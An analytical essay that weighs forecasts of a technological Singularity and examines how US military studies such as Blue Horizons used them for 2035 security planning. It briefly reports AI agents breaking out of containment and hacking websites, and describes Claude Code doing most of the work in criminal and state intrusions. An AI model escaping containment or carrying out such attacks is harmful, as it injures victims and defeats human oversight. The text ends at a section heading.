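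Some people who doubt the short forecasts think today's models lack essential abilities. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet that by the end of 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI now produces machine-checked versions of research-level proofs, so Marcus is close to losing on that task, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is still much harder for AI.

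Others accept that the models will keep improving but expect society to change slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on the economy will take decades, as electricity's did, because organizations must change how they work. FAI similarly expects the typical American's living standards, measured by output per person, to improve only modestly up to about 2035. Society could change slowly even if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is correct.

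Economic data could help settle that disagreement within a few years. Around the start of 2026, Elon Musk forecast double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to recent growth and found that even one quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall far outside the model's predicted range. A quarter at 5% would not, so growth at that rate would be poor evidence that AI had begun to transform the economy.

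## Is the forecast a faith, or a claim of inevitability?

Some critics object to the Singularity thesis as a kind of belief and have little interest in its growth curves or dates. In their view, believers have restated an old religious hope in technical language, mistaken human choices for laws of nature, or fallen for a sales pitch.

### Salvation and the end of an age

Kurzweil expects people to conquer death, leave most of their biology behind and eventually fill the universe with intelligence. Fisher and Severini report that he has called the Singularity our "destiny". He answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary about his life asked him whether God exists.

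The idea also has religious precursors. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015) describes Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought human intelligence would evolve towards an "Omega Point" resembling the mind of God and then spread into the cosmos. Teilhard favoured genetic engineering and a worldwide communications network, so the parallel with Kurzweil extends to the technology.

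The science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008, writes in *The Singularity Cult* (2025) that believers are too clever to worship God and so worship technology, which they hope will let them live forever. This could explain why people keep believing the forecast after its dates pass.

Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Most scientists accepted the Big Bang after 1965, when the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported the faint radiation it had left behind. The religious pattern of catastrophe and salvation also fits too many beliefs to be a useful test. People who warn about nuclear war describe a coming catastrophe and a way to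 be saved from it, and that doesn't make them wrong.

A forecaster's hopes affect how much weight his forecasts deserve. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, which gives him a personal reason to find early dates convincing, and his forecasts about longevity are among his worst. Hope seems to explain less about AI forecasts in general. Armstrong and Sotala tested some critics' suggestion that forecasters tend to place the predicted event just within their own lifetimes, and found no such tendency in their collection.

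Critics can also favour a good story over the facts. Horgan writes that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. But since 2011, drugs that turn the immune system against tumours have kept some people with advanced melanoma alive for many years.

The criticism that the Singularity is a religious belief is strongest against Kurzweil's claims about the purpose of the universe, which no observation could test. His forecast for 2045 does not depend on those claims.

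### Inevitable, likely or unknowable

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. A declaration published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, rejects this belief: "There is nothing inevitable about how AI develops." The signatories, who include Nobel laureates and AI specialists, also reject the argument that governments can't regulate AI because the technology moves too quickly.

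History gives them some support, because a technology's spread isn't inevitable just because it works. Many engineers once expected nuclear power to take over the world's electricity supply. The reactors worked, but their share peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%, because they were expensive and voters in several countries turned against them.

Fisher and Severini sort the two sides of the AI debate by how certain they are as well as by what they expect.

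| Position | View | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Vinge, Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | Long-range forecasting is possible, but growth will level off | Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

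The determinism charge applies only to the top row. Сlaiming that something will happen is weaker than claiming that nobody could stop it. A demographer can forecast next year's births without thinking that anyone has to have a child. But a twenty-year forecast that omits laws and elections is missing some of the causes.

The difference between the two kinds of sceptic matters to planners. A weak sceptic such as Modis offers a rival forecast, which can turn out wrong, as his did for internet use. Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead, so events in 2045 can't prove him wrong, but planners also get no forecast for that year from him.

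Fisher and Severini suspect that some of the weaker beliefs contain hidden strong ones. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organizers ran, where many people may already have believed in the Singularity. A probability from such a survey looks more independent than it is. The later survey of 2,778 AI researchers drew on a much wider group, though its answers had other problems.

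Fisher and Severini go too far when they conclude that the whole dispute depends on questions that science may never fully answer, such as whether a machine can be intelligent at all. They wrote in January 2025, citing economists who doubted that AI trained on human work could do more than copy it. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That answers the practical question of whether AI can do more than copy, though it doesn't tell us what intelligence is.

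### Does competition make it inevitable?

Competition is the best reason to think that nobody will stop developing AI. In 1993 Vinge argued that superhuman machines would give such an advantage that people would build them even if governments forbade it. Fisher and Severini think this "competition explosion" is a separate cause of rapid change, alongside the intelligence explosion. Jack Clark of Anthropic describes the same pressure in *Import AI 458* (2026). He writes that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it gracefully, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development will continue at "breakneck" speed.

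Whether competition forces a race depends on what the winner gets. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1. A country that holds back while its rival races scores 0.

- If racing alone scores 4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries race, although both would prefer that neither did.
- If racing alone scores only 2, because uncontrolled AI is dangerous even to its owner, the best choice depends on the rival. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 3p on average and racing scores 1 + p, so a country should hold back if p is above one-half.

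In the second case, a belief that the race is inevitable can start it. Similarly, in the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first, but Germany had given up on building one in time for the war.

Competition is therefore a real but limited reason to think the Singularity is inevitable. Inspectors who could verify that both sides were holding back would raise p, and an enforceable penalty for racing could turn the first case into the second. Competition also explains only why people try, not whether they succeed. European princes competed for centuries to hire alchemists, who never managed to make gold.

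### Who gains from the forecast?

The artist and technology critic Eryk Salvaggio makes a good case for suspicion in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which discusses a METR report from November 2026 that Anthropic had commissioned. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version, saying it might help other developers. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

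If METR's estimate is right, AI has begun to speed up progress in at least one company, though doubling the pace once doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Anthropic's reason for removing the evidence is plausible, since rivals would copy a better research method. But outsiders can't check the estimate without that evidence, so they should give it less weight than a result they could reproduce. Google DeepMind's report that it had seen no significant speed-up deserves more trust in one respect, because a company has little to gain from reporting that.

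Self-interest can't decide the question by itself because almost everyone in the debate has some. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would keep out their competitors. Andreessen himself invests in AI, and sceptics sell books and lectures. A critic can also explain opposite statements by the same motive, saying that a company calls its product safe to reassure customers and dangerous to show investors how powerful it is.

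### Forecasts that make themselves true

According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the belief that AI is leading to a singularity has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations. Such a forecast might help to fulfil itself. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

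A self-fulfilling forecast will come true unless enough people stop acting on it, whereas a false one will fail however many people believe it. Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps with targets for future chips, and each invested to keep up because it expected the others to.

Money and talent can fulfil only some parts of the Singularity thesis. They can produce more chips and power stations, and perhaps better algorithms, but they can't make a year-long drug trial finish in a month. Public funding for nanotechnology has yet to produce the promised medical robots. Growth in computing capacity is therefore weak evidence for the thesis, since investors who believed the thesis would produce that growth even if it were false. Changes that money can't buy directly, such as longer lives, would be better evidence.

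Belief in a forecast can also stop it from coming true. If enough voters believe that AI is about to transform their lives irreversibly, they may elect governments that prevent the transformation.

### AI as normal technology

The main rival to the Singularity thesis is the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They describe this as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

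In their framework, a technology affects society in four stages. Researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. The last stage is the slowest. Early factories each ran on one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and shafts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced only the engine and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to give each machine its own power and rearrange the factory around the flow of work.

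Narayanan applied this to software in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest spent on deciding what to build and on testing, delivering and maintaining it. On that estimate, even instant, free code would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive. His team also found that AI agents had become far more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. A system that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but if any task might fail, someone has to check them all.

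Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction. The second is harder to test, because an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers might only be persuading donors to do what they already wanted.

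Their position on self-improving AI has shifted somewhat. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their argument held even if AI began to improve itself, because the limits on its power lie mostly outside the system. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern.

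He still doubts that it will. He argues that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are four different things, and that none guarantees another. In a note that September, Narayanan predicted that even if AI did every task in most office jobs, people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and hand over. He thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that governments should regulate any attempt to remove it by letting AI build its successors unaided.

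### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027", disagrees with almost all of this. In the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied that AI would start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and emerge able to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The two teams later wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the "AI 2027" team expects radical change within a decade, possibly including Dyson swarms, vast fleets of satellites that collect a star's energy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth like that from earlier inventions.

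Others think the comparison with electricity fails because AI, unlike electricity, might do the adapting itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the debate depends on whether AI will eventually cover the whole range of human ability, including managing other AI systems. If it does, no work remains for people in the gaps between tasks. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to mental work, but it is unclear what they would move to if AI took that over too.

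These replies weaken the prediction of slow change but don't refute it. Capable AI could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, train the staff and redesign their rota. New companies could also organize themselves around AI from the start, while old ones would have to change. But AI can't license itself to practise medicine, and a hospital may reasonably want years of evidence before it trusts AI with patients.

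Narayanan and Kapoor's account also applies more to benefits than to attacks. A hospital must satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it uses a new system, but a criminal trying to break into the hospital can use that system without anyone's approval. Slow adoption by institutions could even increase the danger if attackers start using new tools years before defenders do.

### Tests that could fail before 2035

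In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago most of his sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved one of the Clay Millennium Problems in mathematics. He says that these things have now happened and complains that many sceptics have chosen new signs to wait for.

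The complaint is fair, but believers can make their claim just as hard to test, as Altman and Clark did when they said the Singularity had already begun. Narayanan and Kapoor have a milder form of the same problem. They call their thesis "almost tautological", decline to describe 2035 or 2045, and say that only evidence about how fast people put AI to use, not a new breakthrough in its abilities, should make anyone doubt them.

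The remedy is to fix the tests now. Each of these could fail before 2035:

| Claim | It fails the test if |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI from 2029 transforms the economy | US output per hour grows by less than 4% a year on average from 2030 to 2033 |
| AI that improves AI causes runaway progress | By the end of 2033, no independent auditor has confirmed three successive doublings of software efficiency, each faster than the last, with AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips |
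| Healthy people will merge with machines in the 2030s | By the end of 2031, no regulator has allowed a late-stage trial of a brain implant in healthy people |

The 4% threshold is about twice the long-run average, so ordinary good years wouldn't reach it. The software test would show directly whether returns to research are high enough for an explosion, though a company would have to give auditors access. The implant test applies only to Kurzweil's and Jensen's versions of the thesis.

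A quiet 2033 should make people less confident in a Singularity in 2045, though it wouldn't prove the thesis false, since a believer could answer that exponential change comes mostly at the end. Suppose a planner gives the thesis a 30% chance, and thinks productivity growth has an 80% chance of passing 4% if the thesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If growth stays below 4%, the planner's estimate should fall to about 9%. If growth passes 4%, the estimate should rise to about 77%. Someone whose estimate wouldn't change in either case isn't treating the Singularity as a forecast.

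## What the forecast was used for in security planning

In 2007 the US Air Force asked officers studying at its Air University in Alabama what exponential technological change would mean for the service. Jensen wrote his paper in the fourth round of that programme. The paper relies on premise 6 of the Singularity thesis, that enough of the expected change arrives by 2035 to matter for security, and shows how a military planner might use such a forecast.

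### The Blue Horizons studies

The Air Force's chief of staff ordered the Blue Horizons studies to inform the service's long-term strategy and investment. Students at two Air University colleges did the research, with help from national laboratories. According to the university's slide presentation *Blue Horizons III* (2009), headquarters told the first group to "validate" that technology was advancing at an exponential rate, which meant confirming the claim rather than testing it. The first two studies concluded that exponential change was "real" and "inevitable", and that governments could influence it only marginally because private companies led it.

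Geis and Hailes, two retired colonels who had helped to lead the programme, were still using the same phrase in *Deterring Emergent Technologies* (2016). They wrote that this century would probably bring 1,000 times as much technological change as the last, and that each decade would contain more than 70 times as much as all of history before 2000. They cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, but his figures don't support the claim about decades. He puts the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and expects the next 20 years' worth to take until about 2014. The first decade of this century would therefore contain less progress than the twentieth century alone.

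Planners worried mainly that cheaper technology would give groups, and eventually individuals, destructive power that only states once had. Air University's *Blue Horizons IV* (2010) counts 192 states, perhaps tens of thousands of groups, more than eight billion individuals and an unknown number of autonomous machines. The figure for individuals is roughly the world's whole population, whereas planners need to know how many people have the motive, skill and means to attack. The closest the briefing comes to such an estimate is a "rough requirement" to track about 200,000 people worldwide.

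The students also expected machines to drive people out of military decisions. Air Force officers describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. As computers speed up, the loop becomes too short for anyone to think. The 2010 briefing cites that year's stock market crash, when trading programs set one another off and the Dow Jones index fell 700 points in five minutes. To keep people useful, the 2009 briefing proposes choosing future leaders partly by their genetics and improving their minds with drugs.

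Militaries began handing the fastest decisions to machines long before this. Since 1980 US warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself because sailors would be too slow. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay in a Marine Corps University journal, describes a wider shift in which people first supervise a machine's decisions and then can no longer keep up with them. But the argument from speed applies to fights that last seconds, and it doesn't follow that a government must let a machine decide whether to go to war or whom to punish afterwards.

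The 2010 study examined how to deter attacks in six areas: nuclear weapons, cyberspace, directed energy, space, nanotechnology and biotechnology (Geis, 2014, *Blue Horizons IV*). Nineteen students researched these areas and then answered two rounds of questionnaires, a procedure called the Delphi method. They judged individuals to be the hardest attackers to deter and identify.

However, respondents thought a group, rather than an individual, was the most likely source of a catastrophic biological attack, and a state the most likely source of one using nanotechnology or directed energy. Geis and Hailes's article gives no figures for cyberspace. These are opinions, and agreement among students who had attended the same course and visited the same laboratories is weak evidence.

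### Jensen's hostile individual

Jensen considered lone attackers in cyberspace unusually hard to stop, because an individual has no supervisor, deadline or rules of engagement and can strike at any moment. He thought one person might also seize millions of computers, including the implants in people's heads, and use them as Napoleon used massed troops.

His answer is "cyber omniscience", the ability to know and monitor nearly all important human activity on networks. It would take in phone calls, web use, purchases, locations, cameras, medical records and what people read. The system would work in stages:

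1. Software quietly searches all network activity for words, actions and patterns that may indicate a threat.
2. When it finds a suspicious person, it automatically starts to monitor that person's calls, email and bank transactions, and can watch through the person's own computer camera.
3. If the behaviour still looks threatening, it alerts the police.
4. In an emergency, it cuts the suspect off from the network before anyone has reviewed the case.

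Jensen writes that by the time people join the investigation, the system "will conclusively identify" a hostile individual or a person of interest. He also says that a person of interest may be innocent, so the system may have established only that someone needs more watching. He accepts that omniscience will not be possible by 2035, because attackers will adapt. The aim is to stay far enough ahead to deter them.

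Blue Horizons used a simple formula for deterrence, which Geis and Hailes trace to the political scientist John Mearsheimer. A rational attacker holds back if

(chance of success × value of success) < (chance of failure × cost of failure).

If an attacker would gain 100 from success and lose 100 from failure, a 60% chance of success gives an expected gain of 60 and an expected loss of 40, so the attack goes ahead. If surveillance cuts the chance of success to 40%, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain and the attacker gives up. Surveillance doesn't deter people who don't care about punishment or who are confident that investigators will blame someone else.

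Jensen proposes three ways to discourage attackers. The government would advertise its ability to identify them, which he calls dissuasion. It would block attacks early, which is denial. It would also threaten punishment, mainly by barring offenders from cyberspace for a set time. For the gravest crimes he suggests "cyber capital punishment", in which the authorities permanently delete the offender's "iCon", Jensen's term for a person's consciousness in cyberspace.

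Courts have already tried a mild form of banishment. When the hacker Kevin Mitnick left prison in 2000, the terms of his release restricted his use of the internet for three years. But in 2017 the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, partly because people rely on such sites for news, jobs and public debate. Jensen's plan would face the same problem. As people depend more on networks, they will fear banishment more, but it will also do more harm to anyone punished by mistake and be harder to justify in court.

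### The Orwell objection

Jensen asks whether his system would create the world of George Orwell's *1984*. He argues that Orwell's state enforces obedience, whereas deterrence leaves people a choice. He also argues that keeping people out of the process protects privacy, because computers disregard what anyone believes until they detect malicious behaviour. He compares the system to traffic cameras, which affect only drivers who run a red light. He suggests that younger people expect less privacy, and he calls for strict rules against misuse.

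The comparison with traffic cameras is weak because a camera at a junction records a specific illegal act after it has happened, while Jensen's system would have to examine everyone's lawful behaviour for signs that someone might commit a crime later. Leaving people a choice doesn't answer Orwell's warning either, since his hero can also choose to obey. People who post holiday photographs haven't agreed to let the government watch them through their laptops.

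Three years later, in June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately after the revelations. In this partial test, publicity about surveillance did change behaviour, as Jensen expected, but it seems to have deterred people who were only reading an encyclopaedia.

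In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Phone records are only a small part of what Jensen wanted to collect, so his system might do better. Still, the programme is the closest thing to his system that anyone has evaluated in public, and its results were poor.

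The system doesn't even prevent the crime in Jensen's own short story. When Eve calls for help, an operator tells her that the system detected her hacker two days earlier but lost track of him when Eve went to download an app. The operator sends a team after him and restores her stolen identity. A well-protected backup could have restored it without surveillance.

### Which parts of the plan need a Singularity?

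Jensen first places the Singularity beyond 2045 and claims only "notable precursors" for 2035, but later writes of approaching "Singularity in 2035". He uses the later phrase to support the most extreme power in his plan, which is letting the system act before a person can intervene. Even if he meant only that the Singularity would be close by 2035, he gives no reason for bringing the date forward.

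Most of the security plan can be justified without forecasting a Singularity. For example, there is already good reason to let software block hostile traffic. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, far too quickly for people to organize a response.

| Part of Jensen's plan | What it requires | Does it need a Singularity? |
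|---|---|---|
| Cyber law and international agreements | Crime that crosses borders | No |
| Monitoring of networks | Capable attackers and many connected devices | No |
| Automatic blocking of attacks | Attacks faster than people can react | No |
| Banishment as a strong deterrent | People who can't live normally offline | No, only deep dependence |
| Deletion of a person's "iCon" | Minds that exist partly in networks | It needs merger |

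Governments have already acted on the first row, before any Singularity. European countries and several others, including the United States, signed a convention on cybercrime in 2001, nine years before Jensen described the field as in its infancy. A United Nations convention on the same subject opened for signature in October 2025.

In ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary argued that it is a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AI instead of using the uneven breakthroughs already available. A planner who ties network security to the Singularity may overreact if the forecast seems convincing, or do too little if it doesn't.

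### What a very accurate system would get wrong

Jensen's plan depends heavily on identifying attackers conclusively, which is extremely difficult when attackers are rare. The following example uses invented numbers that favor the system. Suppose it monitors 300 million people, 300 of whom are planning a serious attack. The passive search flags 99% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. Active monitoring then keeps 99% of the flagged attackers on the list and clears 99% of the innocent people who were flagged.

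| Stage | Attackers | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 300 | 299,999,700 |
| Flagged by the passive search | 297 | About 300,000 |
| Still flagged after active monitoring | 294 | About 3,000 |

After the passive search, only about one flagged person in 1,000 is an attacker, and the system starts reading the email of 300,000 innocent people. After active monitoring, about one flagged person in 11 is an attacker, so cutting off everyone on the list would banish about ten innocent people for every attacker. For 99% of the people flagged by the passive search to be guilty, the search could wrongly flag only about one in 100 million innocent people.

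Real results would probably be worse, because the two stages would tend to make the same mistakes. A security researcher who collects malicious software looks like an attacker in a passive search and would still look like one under closer monitoring.

Screening can be useful even when it produces false alarms. Banks flag large numbers of honest card payments, but customers can usually clear up a mistake by answering a text message. The main fault in Jensen's plan is that it attaches severe, automatic consequences to a weak signal. Geis and Hailes describe a more cautious system, in which software flags unusual behaviour and a human analyst investigates before the government warns, arrests or attacks anyone.

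People also misjudge who is responsible for hostile acts. Geis and Hailes ran exercises in which participants had to work out who was behind a series of such acts against the United States and its allies. The participants had enough information to find the answer, but the vast majority blamed the wrong party, a mistake that could start a war in a real crisis.

### Blue Horizons claims that have come due

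Most of the programme's forecasts concern 2035, but a few have earlier dates.

| Claim | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A display that shows strangers' incomes, credit scores and illnesses (2009) | 2015 | Did not arrive |
| Genetically engineered cures for many diseases (2010) | 2025 | Partly right: several treatments, mostly for rare diseases |
| A trained microbiology student able to make a deadly virus to which nobody could be immune (2010) | 2025 | No known case |
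| Explosives five to ten times as powerful (2016) | 2026 to 2036 | None in service |

The display came closer to reality than the table suggests. In 2024 two Harvard students connected camera glasses to a face-search website and other online tools, and found the names and home addresses of strangers they passed. They could not see tax audits or cancer diagnoses, because the law and separate databases keep such records apart. The obstacle was mostly access to data, which faster computers don't provide.

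The programme's broader forecast of "transparency", a world in which almost everyone can find out almost anything, has been more accurate. Companies now photograph most of the Earth's land from space every day. Rawsthorne points out in *The democratisation of intelligence* that activist groups and individuals can use satellite images and analytical tools that once belonged only to intelligence agencies. This supports the view that power is passing to individuals, though access to information is very different from the ability to cause destruction.

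The claim about viruses is the hardest to judge. Geis and Hailes attribute it to leading scientists at the national laboratories and cite a case from 2000, when Australian researchers accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier, even to vaccinated mice. But those researchers were professionals working with a disease of mice. The lack of an attack is weak evidence that nobody could carry one out, since very few people would want to. The potential harm is so great that governments have reason to prepare even if the forecast date was wrong.

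The figures for explosives are inconsistent. According to the 2010 briefing, nanotechnology could in theory make explosives up to 1,000 times as powerful, which might give a 2,000-pound bomb a yield of 5 to 10 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 2,000 pounds is about 0.9 tonnes, so even a bomb made entirely of an explosive 1,000 times as powerful as TNT would yield only about 0.9 kilotons.

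Chemistry can't provide a thousandfold improvement either. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases only about three times as much energy per kilogram as exploding TNT. Arranging atoms more precisely can help an explosive burn completely, but it can't release more energy than the chemical bonds hold. The briefing presents this as another exponentially improving technology without discussing its limit.

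### Has AI made lone attackers more dangerous?

One person could disrupt a network long before modern AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2017 Russian military intelligence did far more damage with NotPetya, malicious software that cost companies around the world about $10 billion, by a US government estimate.

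AI has since helped individuals attack more targets. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. Attacking that many organizations would previously have taken a team. The AI helped break into networks, choose what to steal and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000.

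Three months later Anthropic described a larger operation by a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points in each attack. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. This account comes from the maker of the tool, but Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how well criminals and spies could use its product.

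These cases support the claim that individuals are becoming more powerful, but not that one individual can threaten a nation's survival. States can use the same tools with more money, better targets and people who know how to use stolen information. An individual may therefore gain a great deal of power without catching up with a state.

AI also helps defenders. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. Defenders have the advantage of access to their own code, but they have to install each repair on every vulnerable machine, because an attacker needs only one machine that they missed.

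Cryptography is where AI could come closest to creating the attacker Jensen feared. The same few encryption methods protect bank payments, private messages and software updates worldwide, so a serious weakness in one could expose a whole country at once. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

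The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that weaknesses the companies had found and reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have good reason not to publish them.

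Blue Horizons expected dangerous power to pass from states to groups and then to individuals. In this case, it appeared first in two of the world's richest AI companies, which then told a state. Individuals could get it later if cheaper models become able to find the same weaknesses. If the cost of the necessary AI kept falling 13-fold a year, an attack that needed $1 million of computing would need about $6,000 two years later. Secrecy could therefore delay such attacks only for a limited time, although the price of doing well on tests may be a poor guide to the price of breaking encryption.

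The danger then depends on whether defenders can replace weak methods before attackers learn to break them, and replacement can be very slow. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that data is genuine, and the US standards agency plans to retire it by the end of 2030. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser called for careful disclosure but argued against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

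### Other pictures of 2035

Within four years, the Air Force's own programme shifted its focus from lone attackers to great powers. Air University's *Blue Horizons 13* (2014) also describes 2035 and still predicts that technology will accelerate, but it focuses on competition with other states, especially China. It recommends long-range aircraft, control of Arctic sea routes and a cyber version of the Cold War plan for nuclear strikes, with targets such as cable junctions and server farms chosen in advance. The programme's belief in exponential change therefore cannot alone have determined which threats it prepared for.

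In 2016, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published their own study of 2035, *The Joint Force in a Contested and Disordered World*. According to ExecutiveGov, the study forecasts six kinds of conflict: ideological violence, threats to US territory, rivalry between powers, disruption of shared spaces such as the seas, struggles over cyberspace, and the reordering of whole regions. Cyberspace is only one of the six, and political rivalry would drive most of them even if technology advanced slowly.

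The UK Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank wrote *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015), which does not represent government policy. Silicon UK reports that the document treats technology as the main driver of military change. The ministry has since withdrawn it in favour of *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026). Replacing it nine years before 2035 is sensible because planners can correct mistakes before too many plans depend on them.

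*TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92*, published by U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command in 2019, discusses the Singularity directly. It divides the years from 2017 to 2050 into an "Era of Accelerated Human Progress", which lasts until 2035, and an "Era of Contested Equality". A short box in the chapter on warfare in the later era defines the Singularity as the point at which AI exceeds humanity's collective intelligence. It gives three possible outcomes: AI improves life in every way, AI escapes human control and threatens humanity, or people enhance their own minds enough to keep up. The pamphlet gives no probability for any of them, so the box is closer to a scenario than a forecast.

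The Army made firmer predictions about ordinary politics. Its pamphlet names Russia as the most capable adversary until China overtakes it around 2030, although the foreword says that the pamphlet does not try to predict the future. By 2022 the US National Defense Strategy already treated China as the main challenge.

*Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (Dear, 2024), a discussion paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, takes the possibility of superintelligence much further and gives probabilities for many of its claims.

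| Dear's claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| More progress by 2035 than in all of human history | 60% |
| AI remains the servant of people | 95% |
| AI researches, invents and builds better than people can, between 2035 and 2050 | 70% |
| Automation ends countries' dependence on people for wealth and armed forces, between 2035 and 2050 | 40% |
| The quick "knock-out blow" in war remains an illusion | 90% |

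Dear's stated probabilities improve on Jensen's paper because a reader can disagree with a number and later check it. But nobody can check the 60% claim without an agreed unit of progress. Like Jensen, Dear also presents a possible future as one that will happen. He writes that the link between population and national power "will be broken", and much of his later picture assumes this, although he gives it only a 40% chance.

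Some of his boldest claims have no chance of coming true. He writes that by 2050 nations and companies will be "populating galaxies with AI-agents", but the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, too far to reach by then. He also misreports the 2023 survey of AI researchers, giving 2040 instead of 2047 as the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving.

Dear's most useful conclusions for a planner are about what would stay the same. He cites crowd forecasts that predict superintelligence in 2032, but he expects most wars to remain long and uncertain if both sides have it. He also expects nuclear weapons to remain the strongest deterrent, because a country losing to a cleverer enemy could still strike back. On his account, a government that fully accepted those forecasts would still need ammunition for a long war and a nuclear force that could survive an attack.

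## Planning for 2035 when forecasts disagree

Security planners can make many decisions without knowing whether the Singularity is coming. Spare ammunition, for example, is useful either way. The difficult decisions are the ones that depend on the forecast, such as whether to build another generation of crewed fighter aircraft. For these, planners need ways to compare choices across several possible futures and to notice early which one is arriving.

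### Why the decisions can't wait

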